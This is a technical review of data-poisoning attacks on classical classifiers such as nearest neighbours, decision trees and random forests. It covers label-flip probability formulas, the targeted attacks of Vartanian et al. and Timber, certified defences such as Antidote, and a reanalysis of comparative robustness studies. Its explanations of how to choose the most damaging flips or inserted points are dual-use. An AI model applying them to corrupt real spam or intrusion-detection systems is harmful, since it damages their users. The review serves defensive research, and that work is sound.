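Suppose someone flips each training label independently with probability *p*, and the three nearest neighbours of an input all had the correct label beforehand. The vote goes wrong if exactly two of the three labels flip, which has a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has a probability of *p*³. The total is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

This comes to 2.8% when *p* is 10% and 15.6% when *p* is 25%. With a single neighbour, the chance of an error is simply *p*. For a larger odd *k*, the same reasoning adds up the probabilities of every losing combination:

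Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, for *j* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*,

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* neighbours from *k*. With 15 neighbours, the chance of a wrong vote is only 0.003% at a flip rate of 10%, and 1.7% at 25%.

The group behind the outlier attack has published figures that allow a test of this formula. Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, in *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, flipped random labels in four computer-security datasets and reported the accuracy of nearest neighbours for several values of *k*. The table shows their results for CTU-13, a collection of 92,212 network-traffic records. The predictions beside them come from the formula and don't appear in the study. They start from the clean baseline and allow for flips that happen to correct an error. (The study also tried *k* = 10, but an even number of votes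 can end in a tie.)

| Labels flipped | *k* = 3, reported | *k* = 3, predicted | *k* = 5, reported | *k* = 5, predicted | *k* = 15, reported | *k* = 15, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 97.80 | – | 97.55 | – | 96.55 | – |
| 10% | 95.06 | 95.1 | 96.52 | 96.7 | 96.50 | 96.5 |
| 15% | 87.13 | 92.0 | 90.90 | 95.0 | 95.95 | 96.5 |
| 25% | 72.00 | 82.9 | 76.14 | 87.7 | 87.52 | 94.9 |

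At 10% the formula fits very well. At 15% and 25% the classifier did much worse than the formula predicts for random flips. The last row looks like the result of a higher flip rate. If 34% of the labels were wrong, the formula would give 72.2% for *k* = 3, 76.6% for *k* = 5 and 87.5% for *k* = 15, all within about half a point of the reported figures. The same rate fits two of the other datasets. For *k* = 3, the formula gives 64.6% on UNSW-NB15 (64.48% reported) and 73.0% on CIC-IDS-2017 (73.49% reported).

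One possible cause is that flips carried over from one poisoning level to the next. If a program flipped a random 10% of the labels, then 15% of the already poisoned labels, then 25% after that, some labels would flip back, and the share of wrong labels would be 10%, 22% and 36%. The printed algorithm does create its poisoned dataset only once, before it loops over the poisoning levels, but the program that produced the table may have worked differently.

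Two other explanations fit less well. The first is that the formula assumes the neighbours originally agreed, but near a class boundary a single flip can overturn a two-to-one vote. That would also lower accuracy at the 10% level, where there is almost no gap to explain. The second is that the test set might contain flipped labels too. Even a perfect classifier would then score only about 90% at the 10% level, but the study reports 96.50% for *k* = 15.

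The discrepancy affects one of the study's main conclusions. Paracha and colleagues report that performance deteriorates suddenly between 10% and 15% poison, and they recommend that range as the most effective for an attacker. The formula predicts a gradual decline for nearest neighbours, so the sudden drop may come from how the experiment applied the flips.

### Choosing the most harmful point

Extra neighbours give much less protection against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Overturning a unanimous vote on one input takes two flips when *k* is 3 and eight when *k* is 15. Eight labels are about 0.01% of a training set the size of CTU-13.

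An attacker who can insert examples may be able to change several predictions at once. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, treated this as a geometry problem. Suppose the ten-message spam filter uses one neighbour, and a spammer wants message 8 delivered. Its nearest neighbour, message 3, is 1.41 away, so the filter will deliver message 8 if the spammer inserts a message labelled "legitimate" anywhere within a circle of radius 1.41 around it. The circle around message 7 has a radius of 1. The two circles overlap, so one message inserted in the overlap would get both delivered.

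In this case no real email would work, because the narrow overlap contains no whole-number word counts. An attacker can add restrictions to the search, such as requiring whole-number counts, but they generally weaken the attack.

With many targets, the best position is the one inside the largest number of overlapping circles, or balls when there are more than two features. Vartanian and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, even when the classifier uses one neighbour and the attacker inserts one point. A fast method that always found it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The difficulty comes from the number of features. An older algorithm from marketing research is feasible with only a few, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

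Their own attack looks for pairs of balls that overlap, then groups of three, then larger groups. It keeps the best point found so far, so the attacker can stop the search at any time. To insert several points, it repeats the search after each one. If every search runs to the end, the result is at least 63% as good as the best possible attack when *k* is 1, and at least 32% as good when *k* is 3.

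Vartanian and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 MNIST digits with *k* = 1. Each attacker tried to make the classifier assign 50 target images to a particular digit. Ten inserted images, or 0.1% of the training set, changed the prediction for more than half of the targets. The attack was similarly effective on smartphone-sensor recordings of activities such as walking and sitting. Attacks are easiest when *k* = 1, since a larger *k* can require several copies of each inserted point.

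More features made the attack stronger. On artificial data with ten targets, the best single poison point changed about three predictions with two features and all ten with 32. In many dimensions, random points are typically about 1.4 times as far from one another as from their common centre. A poison point near the centre can therefore become the nearest neighbour of every target.

This suggests compressing the features before training. Reducing the MNIST images from 784 features to 32 lowered the attack's success by 12–26%, depending on the number of inserted points, and raised the classifier's error only from 10.2% to 10.3%. The trade-off was poor on the sensor data, where compression lowered the attack's success by 8–11% and raised the error from 8.7% to 11.1%.

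For label flips there is an algorithm with a stronger guarantee. Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, consider a dataset of *n* points with two classes and an attacker who can flip a fixed number of labels. Their algorithm works in three steps:

1. Divide the data at random into clusters, with larger clusters where the points are sparse, so that most points have all *k* neighbours in their own cluster.
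2. Within each cluster, try every possible set of flips and record the best set of each size.
3. Work out how to distribute the available flips among the clusters.

On average, the resulting attack causes at most ε*n* fewer errors than the best possible one, where ε is a tolerance the attacker chooses. The shortfall comes only from points whose neighbours are in another cluster. For a fixed *k*, ε and number of features, the running time grows in proportion to *n*.

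The fixed part of the running time is enormous, however. With two features, three neighbours and a tolerance of 10%, the theoretical limit on the size of a single cluster is more than 10¹⁴⁰ points. Any real dataset could therefore fit into one cluster, and the algorithm would then have to try every combination of flips. The paper contains no experiments, and its result is best read as describing how the difficulty grows with the size of the data.

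### Certificates from the size of a majority

The vote also limits what an attacker can do. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, let the attacker add, remove or change any training examples. Each such change can at worst replace one vote for the winning label with one vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has *s*ₐ votes and the runner-up *s*_b, the prediction therefore survives any attack on up to

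⌈(*s*ₐ − *s*_b)/2⌉ − 1

examples, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. (If the gap is even and the classifier breaks ties in favour of the winner, it survives one more.) This is a certificate, a proof that no attack within the stated limit can change the prediction, and computing it takes no more than counting votes.

In the ten-message filter with *k* = 3, the neighbours of message 7 all have the same label, as do those of message 9, so no single change can alter either prediction. The vote on message 8 is two to one, so a single change could reverse it, and the filter already misclassifies message 10. The certified accuracy, a lower bound on test accuracy under any attack of a given size, is therefore 50% for one poisoned example. An attacker can reduce accuracy to 50% by flipping the label of message 1.

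Jia and colleagues set *k*, the number of neighbours that vote, to 5,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If 3,000 neighbours vote for one label and 1,400 for the next, up to 799 poisoned examples can't change the prediction. But a vote that large includes many images that don't resemble the input, since MNIST has only about 6,000 training images of each digit. A smaller *k* gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew.

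They also studied radius neighbours, a variant in which every training example within a fixed distance votes. This allows a stronger proof that considers several test inputs together. Suppose a filter sorts mail into spam, newsletters and personal messages. It predicts "spam" for one message and "personal" for another, and in both cases "newsletter" is second, five votes behind. An attacker who can change three training examples could turn them into newsletters close to both messages, which would add three "newsletter" votes to each count. The attacker would still have to remove two spam votes from the first message and two personal votes from the second, but changing three examples allows only three removals, so at least one prediction must survive. This argument fails for ordinary nearest neighbours, because an added example also pushes an old one out of the vote.

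When the attacker could poison 1,000 MNIST examples, considering inputs together raised the certified accuracy of radius neighbours by 15.1%. It was then 22.9% higher than that of bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the data and takes a vote, and 40.8% higher than that of a similar defence that trains each model on a separate part of the data. One poisoned example can corrupt several models in these defences, but only one neighbour in radius neighbours.

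The choice of features mattered at least as much. Features from CLIP, a neural network pre-trained on 400 million captioned images, raised the certified accuracy of nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 by 43.0% when the attacker could poison 500 examples. The proof of that accuracy assumes that nobody poisoned CLIP's own training data.

If a method fails to certify a prediction, an attack that changes it may or may not exist. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, try to settle such cases. Their method first uses a quick approximation to rule out most possible attacks, then tests the rest until it finds one that changes the prediction or has ruled them all out. In their experiments, it could determine whether such an attack existed for most test inputs.

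### One flip in a decision tree

A decision tree chooses its splits by measuring how mixed the labels are. A common measure is entropy. For a group in which a share *q* of the examples is spam, it equals

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

Entropy is zero if all the labels agree and one if they are evenly divided. The information gain of a split is the entropy of the whole group minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by their sizes. The learning algorithm uses the split with the largest gain.

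The ten-message filter starts with three spam and three legitimate training messages, which have an entropy of 1. Splitting them by whether "free" occurs at least twice separates the classes perfectly, for a gain of 1. Splitting them by whether "meeting" occurs puts three legitimate messages and one spam message in the same part. That part has an entropy of 0.81 and contains four of the six messages, so the gain is 1 − (4/6 × 0.81) = 0.46.

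If an attacker relabels message 3 as legitimate, there are two spam and four legitimate messages, with an entropy of 0.92. Now "meeting" separates them perfectly, and "free" doesn't:

| Test | Gain before the flip | Gain after the flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "free" at least twice | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| "meeting" at least once | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Flipping one label has changed the test at the root of the tree, and with it every prediction rule. Flipping the label of message 4 instead would have a smaller effect. The "free" test would still have the largest gain, so it would stay at the root, and only the branch with messages 4, 5 and 6 could change.

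Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, use this difference to speed up a white-box label-flipping attack. They describe Timber as the first white-box attack designed for decision trees. In the simplest, greedy approach, the attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retraining the tree each time, then keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most and repeats the search for the next one. With 5,000 training examples and 500 flips, this means training up to 2.5 million trees.

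Timber avoids most of that work by marking, at each node of the tree, the "stable" examples, whose labels could flip without changing the node's best split. Finding them takes little computation because the gain depends only on the number of labels of each class on each side of the split. This leaves four kinds of flip to check, one for each combination of class and side. For example, a split with four positive examples and one negative on the left, and two positive and four negative on the right, has a gain of 0.16. Flipping a positive example on the left lowers the gain to 0.05, while flipping the negative one raises it to 0.44. On the right, flipping a positive example raises it to 0.31, and flipping a negative one lowers it to 0.07. Timber calculates these values for every possible split and checks whether another split would overtake the current best.

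To test a flip, Timber follows the example down the tree to the first node where the example isn't stable and retrains the tree only from there. This reduces computation because a single label rarely changes the root in a large dataset, and the nodes further down contain fewer examples. The result is the same as that of the plain greedy attack.

A faster version stops searching as soon as it finds a flip that lowers accuracy at all. It begins with the flips that require the least retraining, so it often stops early. Both versions keep every flip they make, so neither is guaranteed to find the best combination.

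### Proving that a tree's prediction will hold

Some predictions stay the same under any small poisoning attack. Proving this for a decision tree takes more than counting votes, because the attack can also change the tree's splits. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, developed a program called Antidote to prove it. Antidote assumes that an attacker may have added up to *n* unknown examples to the training set. If removing any set of up to *n* examples before training would leave the prediction unchanged, the attacker can't have influenced it.

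Their small example has 13 points on a line, coloured white or black. The tree splits them at 10, with seven white and two black points on the left and four black points on the right. It therefore classifies an input of 5 as white. To check whether this prediction would change if an attacker had added up to two of the points, one could train 92 trees, one for each way of removing up to two points. With 1,000 points, of which up to ten might have been added, there would be about 10²³ trees.

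Antidote handles all these training sets together by calculating ranges. Whichever two points are removed, splitting at 10 remains a best choice. The white share on the left then ranges from 5/7, if both removed points were white, to 1, if both were black. White keeps its majority throughout this range, which proves that the prediction is the same for all these training sets. When several splits could be the best, Antidote follows all of them, but only along the branches that the input would take.

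On MNIST images of 1 and 7, with 13,007 training examples and a tree two levels deep, Antidote proved 38 of 100 test predictions safe from 64 added images, or about 0.5% of the training set. These proofs took about 800 seconds on average and covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets. For one image of a 7, Antidote proved the prediction safe from 192 added images.

The other 62 predictions may be safe too, because the ranges include values that cannot occur. Antidote has a fast mode that merges possible trees and a precise mode that keeps them separate. With black-and-white images, a tree three levels deep and 64 added images, the fast mode proved 15 predictions safe in less than a second each. The precise mode proved 52 safe but took 32 seconds. With a four-level tree, the precise mode took 933 seconds on average, and practical trees are often deeper.

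Sometimes a proof fails because the prediction really is fragile. On the iris dataset, a tree with a single split puts equal numbers of two species in the same group. One added flower could decide which species the tree predicts for that group, so Antidote could prove very little. A second split separates the species and makes the predictions more stable.

These proofs don't apply to Timber, which flips labels. Removing an inserted example restores the original training set, but removing an example whose label was flipped leaves the set without the correctly labelled original.

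### Why forests dilute random flips

A random forest also classifies by vote, so the formula for neighbours is a useful starting point. If random flips gave each tree a 15% chance of misclassifying an input, and the trees erred independently, a majority of 15 trees would be wrong 0.06% of the time.

Real trees' errors aren't independent, because the trees train on many of the same labels. In a large training set, any one example appears in the random samples of about 63% of the trees, so most trees train on each flipped label. But each tree considers different features at its splits, and a flipped example usually affects only a small region around it, with a different shape in every tree. An input that falls into this region in one tree often falls outside it in the others, which then outvote that tree. Paracha and colleagues similarly attribute the forest's resilience in their experiments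 to averaging the trees' predictions, which dilutes the errors.

This protection depends on the wrong labels being scattered. An attacker can choose label flips that damage many trees in the same place, and Timber does so by measuring the effect of each flip on the whole forest. It marks the stable examples in every tree separately and retrains only the affected branches. The method doesn't extend easily to boosted trees, because each tree is trained to correct the errors of earlier ones, so changing one tree changes what the later trees learn.

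Calzavara and colleagues tested Timber on forests for four public datasets, flipping up to 10% of the training labels and only those of the positive class. The table shows how long each attack took at the 10% level:

| Dataset | Greedy | Timber | Greedy, early stopping | Timber, early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk2 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
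| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Breast-Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

The time saved depended on how often a flip affected only a small branch, which was common on Musk2 and Spambase. On Wine, most flips required retraining on more than half of the data, and on the small Breast-Cancer dataset the extra bookkeeping made full Timber slower than the plain greedy attack.

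To measure the damage, they used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It equals one for a perfect classifier. The next table gives the scores with 10% of the labels flipped, and the scores of two defences against full Timber:

| Dataset | Clean | Timber | Timber, early stopping | Timber, relabelling defence | Timber, bagging defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
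| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Forests are therefore much less robust to poison designed for them than to the images that Demontis and colleagues optimised against other models. But the attacked forests were unusually small, with two to 15 trees. They also lacked random sampling of the training examples, so every tree was trained on every flipped label. Both choices probably made the attack easier, and the results don't show how well a standard forest of 100 trees would resist it.

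An attack could also do much of the damage without detailed knowledge of the model. On Musk2, a black-box attack designed for naive Bayes spam filters lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.49 within seconds. The best version of Timber, which uses that knowledge, lowered it to 0.34.

The relabelling defence gives each training example the label of its nearest neighbours if enough of them agree. The bagging defence trains many forests on small subsets of the data and takes a vote among them. Each defence recovered some of the loss on every dataset, but on average the score remained 0.16 to 0.17 below the clean one. Calzavara and colleagues tuned both defences for the best result on validation data, but they calculated the flips against the undefended forest. An attacker who knew about the defence could target it directly, so the remaining damage is a lower limit on what such an attacker could do.

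A vote among forests can also be provably robust to flipped labels if each training example is used to train only one forest. A hash function, which turns an example's features into a fixed but arbitrary number, can assign each example to a forest. One flipped label then corrupts at most one forest, so the argument about majorities among neighbours applies again. For example, if 21 forests all agree, flipping ten labels cannot change the result.

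Ten flipped labels in a training set of 1,000 examples are 1% of the total. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2023), Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues tested hash-based ensembles of random forests at far higher rates. Calzavara and colleagues report that Anisetti's team flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels at random, and that performance deteriorated even with the defence. This is to be expected, because random flips at such rates reach every forest in the ensemble. Each forest trains on about the same share of wrong labels as a single large forest would, but has fewer examples from which to learn the correct rule.

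## Studies that test several classifiers together, 2020 to 2026

An attack such as Timber works on one kind of classifier, so its results can't be used to rank forests against SVMs or naive Bayes. Several research groups have tried to rank classifiers by training them on the same poisoned data. Most of these groups flipped labels at random, which is easy and treats every classifier alike, but is much weaker than an attack that chooses which labels to flip.

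Dunn, Moustafa and Turnbull (2020), in *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested intrusion detectors, which sort network traffic into normal and hostile. Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar (2022), in *Data poisoning attacks against machine learning algorithms*, covered a wider range of tasks. Paracha and colleagues (2024) ran the random-flip study whose nearest-neighbour results didn't fit the voting formula. Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, used traffic from connected household and industrial devices, known as the Internet of Things (IoT). Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used small images.

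| Study | Classifiers | Data | Attacks and rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dunn and colleagues | Forest, gradient boosting, naive Bayes, neural network | Two network-traffic datasets | Random flips, 5–30% |
| Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar | SVM, logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent, forest, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours | Spam, botnet, malware and breast cancer | Random and distance-based flips |
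| Paracha and colleagues | SVM, decision tree, forest, nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, perceptron | Four security datasets | Random flips, 5–25% |
| Wulnye and colleagues | Forest, gradient boosting, logistic regression, neural network | Three IoT datasets | Label flips and three attacks on features, no stated rate |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Logistic regression, linear SVM, forest | MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes | Random flips and backdoors, 5–20% |

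All five studies report accuracy and the F1 score or its components, precision and recall. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

### The rankings

Two further studies help show how much the results vary. *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks* (Butt, Hussien and colleagues, 2023) tested four classifiers on an old network-traffic dataset. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) tested ten on Windows malware. Both studies included XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting.

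| Study | Attack | Most robust | Least robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dunn and colleagues | Random flips | Forest | Naive Bayes |
| Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar | Random and distance-based flips | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
| Paracha and colleagues | Random flips | Forest | Decision tree |
| Wulnye and colleagues | Four attacks | Forest, gradient boosting | Logistic regression, neural network |
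| Khan and Abusaqer | Random flips | Forest | Logistic regression (digits), linear SVM (clothes) |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Backdoors | None | All three |
| Butt and colleagues | Random flips | No clear order | No clear order |
| Butt and colleagues | Distance-based flips | Forest, XGBoost | Logistic regression, SVM |
| Bhargava and Stamp | Random flips | Neural network, then SVM | Forest |

The table's entries for Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar rely on averages that Paracha and colleagues compiled from the study, 74% for nearest neighbours and 57% for naive Bayes. These are accuracies after poisoning, not drops in accuracy. In their abstract, Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar name no best-performing classifier and stress that the results depend heavily on the dataset.

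Forests perform well in most of the random-flip tests, with one clear exception. Findings for the other classifiers are much less consistent, and some of the differences probably come from how the researchers applied the flips or scored the results.

### Scoring against flipped labels

In the tests by Dunn and colleagues, the forest, gradient boosting and the neural network each lost about 5 points of accuracy when 5% of the labels were flipped, 10 points at 10% and 20 points at 20%. They conclude that these classifiers are not robust to any level of poisoning. But it would be strange for three such different learners to lose almost the same amount, and a forest of 150 trees should lose far less than 20 points when 20% of the labels are flipped at random.

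A likelier explanation is that some of the labels used for scoring were wrong too. The study used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other nine. If the researchers ran this on the poisoned data, a correct prediction counted as an error whenever the record had a flipped label. A classifier with true accuracy *a*, scored against labels of which a share *p* is wrong, would appear to have an accuracy of

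*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*.

On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, the forest's clean baseline was 98.9%. If poisoning had done no harm, its scores at the first three flip rates would have been 94.0%, 89.1% and 79.3%, according to the formula. The reported scores were 93.9%, 88.9% and 78.8%. These results therefore fit the view that forests resist random flips, although the study's authors concluded the opposite.

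The correction also changes the results for naive Bayes. On the other dataset, ToN_IoT, its reported accuracy rose from 88.4% to 91.3% at 5% flips, then fell to 86.9%, 77.7% and 51.2%, the last at 30% flips. Solving the formula for *a* gives about 96% at the first three poisoning rates and 53% at the last, so moderate poisoning would have improved the classifier. That can happen if some features hardly vary within a class, because the clean model assigns almost no probability to small deviations. Flipped labels widen the model's bell curves and make it less overconfident.

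Dunn and colleagues attribute the poor results of naive Bayes to increasingly distorted probabilities. This fits the result at 30%, where the classifier raised false alarms on 80% of normal traffic, but it doesn't explain the improvement at 5%.

### How many labels were wrong

Paracha and colleagues found that randomly flipping 15% of the labels in UNSW-NB15 reduced the random forest's accuracy by 8.5% and the decision tree's by 15.04%. They judged the decision tree the most affected of their six classifiers. However, their nearest-neighbour results suggest that flips may have carried over from one poisoning level to the next, which would make the share of wrong labels higher than the stated rate.

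The naive Bayes results allow a separate check. The study gives two "class probabilities" for each dataset, which appear to be the shares of the two classes in the training data. For CIC-IDS-2017 they are 0.64 and 0.36 without poison, 0.61 and 0.39 at 10%, and 0.58 and 0.42 at 15%. Flipping 15% of the labels at random would reduce 0.64 to about 0.60 (0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.15). Reducing it to 0.58 would require about 21% of the labels to be wrong, which is close to the 22% produced by flipping 10% and then another 15%.

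If flips accumulated over all five levels, 42% of the labels were wrong at the level described as 25%. The study's "adversarial success rate" supports this too. By definition it is the share of poisoned examples that the model misclassifies, but some of the printed values are negative, which a share can't be. They look more like relative falls in accuracy. For the SVM on CIC-IDS-2017, for example, the value is 0.36 at the highest level, and the text reports a 35.14% fall in accuracy. Read this way, the values for CTU-13 are:

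| Stated flip rate | Wrong labels if flips accumulated | Fall for decision tree | Fall for nearest neighbours | Fall for forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 14% | 16% | 2% | 3% |
| 15% | 25% | 28% | 16% | 18% |
| 20% | 35% | 36% | 26% | 21% |
| 25% | 42% | 39% | 35% | 35% |

A tree that keeps splitting until all the labels in each part agree will copy wrong labels into its predictions. It should lose roughly one point of accuracy for each percent of wrong labels. The tree's losses follow the second column much more closely than the first. (The figures in the study don't all agree with one another. For the tree on UNSW-NB15 at 15%, the success rate is 0.27, although the abstract reports a fall of 15.04%.)

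The accumulated flips wouldn't change the tree's rank, because every classifier trained on the same labels, but they would affect what the study implies about forests. On CTU-13, forests lost 3% of their accuracy with perhaps 14% of the labels wrong. They lost 35% only when nearly half the labels were wrong, and by then they did no better than nearest neighbours.

### Why decision trees and naive Bayes change places

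When Paracha and colleagues flipped the labels of outliers instead of random examples, trees were among the most resilient classifiers and naive Bayes among the most affected. The test had weaknesses, but how the two classifiers work is also a reason to expect a reversal.

Random flips put wrong labels everywhere, including the regions where most test examples lie. A fully grown tree isolates each wrong label in its own small region and misclassifies any test example that falls there. When the wrong labels are all on outliers, few test examples fall into those regions. A shallow tree has too few splits to isolate single examples, so random flips should reduce its accuracy much less, but none of these studies compared trees of different depths.

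Paracha and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy by arguing that flipped labels change which features the tree relies on. On BotDroid, a dataset of only 1,367 records, the importance of the leading feature fell from 0.90 to 0.61 when 10% of labels were flipped. A drop like this would be expected if the tree needs extra splits to isolate wrong labels and uses any feature that separates them. But the importance was still 0.60 at 15%, and the study reports its sharpest loss of accuracy between 10% and 15%. The change in features therefore seems to be a side effect of fitting wrong labels and doesn't explain the size of the loss.

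Gaussian naive Bayes has the opposite pattern. In the earlier example, where benign tumours average 12 and malignant ones 18, flipping 20% of the labels in both classes moves the averages to 13.2 and 16.8. Both bell curves widen equally, so the boundary stays at 15 and accuracy doesn't change. Flipping labels in only one class moves the boundary, as does flipping the labels of extreme values. If the classes differ in size, even random flips move it.

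Naive Bayes can therefore rank near the top or the bottom depending on which labels the attacker flips. Paracha and colleagues describe it as little affected by random flips, partly because its class probabilities barely changed. Those probabilities would hardly change in any fairly balanced dataset, however badly the flips distorted the bell curves. The study's success rates for naive Bayes and the SVM are also identical at every level on all four datasets. Two such different classifiers wouldn't produce the same 20 values by chance, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

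### Linear classifiers need enough data

Khan and Abusaqer avoided both problems. They retrained each classifier separately for every poisoning level and scored it on clean images. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each collection, and gave each poisoned image a random wrong label from the other nine classes. The table shows the accuracy drops:

| Images | Classifier | Clean baseline | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
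| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Digits | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Digits | Forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clothes | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Clothes | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Clothes | Forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Khan and Abusaqer conclude that the two linear classifiers were more sensitive to wrong labels in this experiment, and warn that the forest's result doesn't show that it is robust in general.

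The linear classifiers probably did poorly because they had only about ten training images for each of the 784 pixels. With so little data, a linear classifier can partly fit individual wrong labels. Given enough data, scattered label flips mostly cancel out, as Angluin and Laird's theory suggests.

The results of Butt and colleagues fit this explanation. They had 125,973 training records with 41 features, or about 3,000 records per feature. Random label flips at 20% raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 85.8% to 87.0%, left the SVM almost unchanged at about 85%, and lowered the forest slightly, from 82.5% to 80.9%. In their tables, accuracy rose for three of the four models, although they write that the performance of all the models decreased significantly. Khan and Abusaqer could test the explanation by repeating their experiment with all 60,000 training images.

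When Butt and colleagues instead flipped labels close to the decision boundary, the accuracy of logistic regression fell to 54.9% and that of the SVM to 56.9%, with the SVM classifying every record as an attack. The forest scored 82.9%, slightly above its clean baseline. The SVM's drop is surprising because earlier experiments on SVMs had found flips near the boundary less harmful than flips far from it. Butt and colleagues give a distance threshold of 0.5 but not the number of labels within it. If it was far more than 20%, the two attacks weren't of equal size, and the comparison can't show that choosing labels by distance caused the extra damage.

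The study by Wulnye and colleagues is also hard to interpret without the flip rate. They report that label flipping lowered accuracy by up to 40%, with the largest losses for logistic regression and the neural network. Each of their datasets had more than a million records and at most 116 variables. With so much data, a moderate rate of random flips shouldn't harm a linear classifier that much. The researchers may have flipped a large share of the labels, flipped mainly in one direction, or measured accuracy against flipped labels.

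Their other three attacks changed features by inserting extreme values, adding artificial outliers, or altering malicious records to resemble normal traffic. On one dataset, CICIoT2023, logistic regression and the neural network lost the most performance, while the forest and gradient boosting lost less. This makes sense for extreme values, because a tree only checks whether a value is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 5, values of 10 and 1,000 have the same effect on the tree, but 1,000 can have a hundred times the effect of 10 on a linear score. Wulnye and colleagues also conclude that models tolerate random noise better than targeted manipulation, but they would need to compare the attacks at equal rates to support that.

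Accuracy may understate the damage in these tests. On CICIoT2023, the forest trained on clean data had an accuracy of 99.29% but an F1 score of only 74.24%, which suggests that it already missed many of the rarer attack types. Poisoning could make those harder to detect without lowering overall accuracy by much.

### When a forest resists random flips

The random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy in Khan and Abusaqer's label-flipping tests, or 15 of the 2,000 test images. On the clothing images it lost less with 20% of the labels flipped than with 5%, so the differences between its results are mostly chance. But having ten classes made the test easier. When 20% of a class's labels are changed at random to the nine other classes, each wrong class gets about 2% of the labels and the correct class keeps 80%, whereas with two classes the one wrong class gets all 20%.

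A forest can also do well with two classes if the flips are really random and the test labels are clean. *BRFID*, a September 2026 study of federated intrusion detection, gives some evidence of this. In federated learning, several organisations train models on their own data and combine the models without sharing the data. In *BRFID*, one of three participants flipped labels in its training set. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the accuracy of that participant's forest on a shared test set from 99.96% to 97.65%, and flipping 60% lowered it to 84.33%. The combined forest remained stable because the two honest participants could outvote the third.

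The 84% accuracy with 60% of labels flipped looks too high. With two classes and random flips in both directions, most labels would be wrong, and accuracy should fall below 50%. If the flips only relabeled attacks as normal traffic, the forest would still classify most normal traffic correctly, which could explain the result. The result at 40% would then also come from a milder kind of flipping than the other studies used.

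Bhargava and Stamp's study is the main exception. They used 8,054 malware samples from seven families and flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family. The SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. The forest started with a higher accuracy, about 98% compared with 96% for the SVM, but declined almost linearly. They call it the least robust of the ten models.

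The SVM's result is less surprising than it sounds, because the changed labels are spread at random among six other families. If 60% of the labels in a family change, the correct label still accounts for 40% and each wrong one for 10%. The correct label stays the most common until about 86% have changed.

The same advantage should have helped the forest, but it didn't. One possible reason is that some samples had few close neighbours, so most trees learned from the same wrong labels and made the same mistakes. Another is that the forest was too small, but the paper doesn't give the number of trees.

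The paper is inconsistent about which labels were flipped. One passage refers to the test set and others to the training data. The training labels are more likely, because flipping test labels would have lowered the score of any accurate classifier in proportion to the flip rate, and the SVM's score stayed level.

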